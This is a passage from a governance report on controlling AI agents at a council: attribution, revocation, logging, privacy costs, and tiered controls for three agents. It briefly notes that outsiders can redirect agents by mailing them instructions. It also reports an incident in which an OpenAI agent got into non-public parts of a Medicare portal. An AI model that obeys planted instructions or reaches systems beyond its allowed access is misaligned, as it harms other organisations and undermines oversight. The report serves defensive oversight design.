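A finance manager might ask why the agent has to pass a test that nobody applied to the two nightly jobs or the four employees on SVC_FIN. No researcher seems to defend this view, but it deserves an answer. Organisations have run unlogged scripts and shared accounts for decades, and a faulty script can damage thousands of records in a night. Banning the agent while leaving everyone else on the shared account would improve security very little. It could even weaken oversight, because an agent behind a checkpoint would leave a better record of its actions than the staff who replaced it.

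The best reason for a stricter rule for agents is that scripts and employees offer substitutes for a log, while agents mostly do not. A programmer can work out what a script did by reading it and its input file, which is how the council accounted for 160 of the changes made on the night of day 3. An employee can answer questions and risks dismissal for misconduct. An agent may act differently on the same input, its explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and an outsider can redirect it by sending a letter containing instructions.

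This reason justifies a stricter rule for programs that choose their own actions, whatever they are called. If a model only sorts invoices into three categories and ordinary code does the rest, the program is much closer to a script. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider such alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, or to drop low-value processes, because either option may carry less risk. The council could use ordinary code to pay invoices that match a purchase order exactly, and give the agent only the exceptions. If nine in ten invoices matched, the agent would handle a tenth as many as it does now.

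The manager's comparison is also a good argument for giving the jobs and the staff their own accounts.

### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Fuller logging has drawbacks. OMB withdrew its 2021 rules partly because most agencies could not meet them at a reasonable cost. Bengio and colleagues report Google's warning that logs can become targets for attack because they may contain sensitive inputs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can also conflict with data protection law.

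Suppose an agent reads 200 personnel files a day and the council logs their full contents for 180 days. The log would then hold up to 36,000 copies of personnel files, perhaps with weaker protection than the originals. An intruder who got into the log could read those copies without breaking into the personnel system.

A log that names the person behind each task also records that person's working day. For a finance officer, for example, it shows when they started, how fast they worked and what they needed help with. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not limit what managers may do with the logs.

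Nian and colleagues reply that cost and privacy should shape what an organisation records but do not justify giving up on records. They support this partly with the short delay that a checkpoint adds. That answers a worry about speed, but not one about staff time or privacy. More useful answers come from designing the log carefully. Besides leaving out the contents of the files the agent reads, an organisation can:

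- replace employees' names with codes, and let someone outside their department hold the list that links the two
- record every access to the log itself
- ban the use of the log for judging employees' performance.

Storing a hash instead of the data gives less protection when the data is short. A British bank account number has eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. The council would need a hash that also depends on a secret key.

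Employees can benefit from good records too. An accurate log would clear an officer of actions an agent took under the officer's login. An OpenAI proposal, described by Bengio and colleagues, would give users a ledger of what an agent did for them, so employees could check the entries made in their names.

The objection still has some force, because an organisation cannot trace a task to a person without recording who set it. If an agent can do little harm, a detailed log of employees' questions could intrude on their privacy more than the risk justifies. The amount of logging should therefore depend on the task.

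### Three deployments

One agent at the council answers questions using public documents, another reads personnel records, and a third can change payments. In the table, "evidence" means that an incident, test or audit supports the need for the condition. Nobody has shown that the conditions are sufficient, since no study has compared organisations that met them with ones that did not.

| Agent | Purpose | Minimum condition | Basis |
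|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Attribution | Its own key and a log of its outgoing requests | Judgement |
| Public documents | Revocation | A way to stop it and cancel its key; no other credentials on its machine | Evidence |
| Public documents | Reconstruction | Request log kept for six months | Judgement |
| Personal records | Attribution | Its own account; a checkpoint that logs each record opened and who asked | Evidence |
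| Personal records | Revocation | A checkpoint that can refuse the next request; a daily cap on records | Evidence for the refusal, judgement for the cap |
| Personal records | Reconstruction | Protected log of reads, kept for a year | Evidence for the log, judgement for the year |
| Payments | Attribution | Its own account; a named officer's approval for each change to bank details | Evidence |
| Payments | Revocation | A checkpoint that can refuse the next request; regular drills; a delay before paying new accounts | Evidence for the refusal and delay, judgement for the drills |
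| Payments | Reconstruction | Old and new values, with daily copies of the supplier table that the agent cannot alter, kept for two years | Evidence for the contents, judgement for the two years |

The council can deploy the first agent without repairing any old logs, because the agent does not access the old systems. But the council has to restrict the agent to public documents by technical means, not only by instruction. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending when it got into non-public parts of the Australian Medicare portal. The council's agent should fetch pages through a program that allows only listed websites and cannot submit forms or run commands. The request log matters because any harm would probably fall on another organisation, which might not discover it for months. OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach, so keeping the log for six months leaves a reasonable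 margin.

Good records matter most for the second agent, even though changing payments sounds more dangerous, because a wrongful read may leave no other trace. The council should not deploy this agent until it can reach the files only through a checkpoint that records every read.

Revoking access also helps less with this agent, because the council cannot undo a read. At 40 calls a minute, the agent could read up to 2,400 files during an hour's delay, but a cap of 100 files a day would limit that to 100. The right cap depends on how many files the work requires. The agent should also have no way to send data outside the council.

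The payment agent needs the most controls, but the council can add almost all of them without altering the finance system. Billing frauds typically last 14 months before anyone detects them, so the AI Act's six months would be too short a retention period. Two years would cover the typical case, though not the longest ones. The officer's approval is the condition most likely to fail, because it depends on someone having time to call the supplier. If the council cannot spare that time, the agent should only prepare changes and payments for an officer to check and enter.
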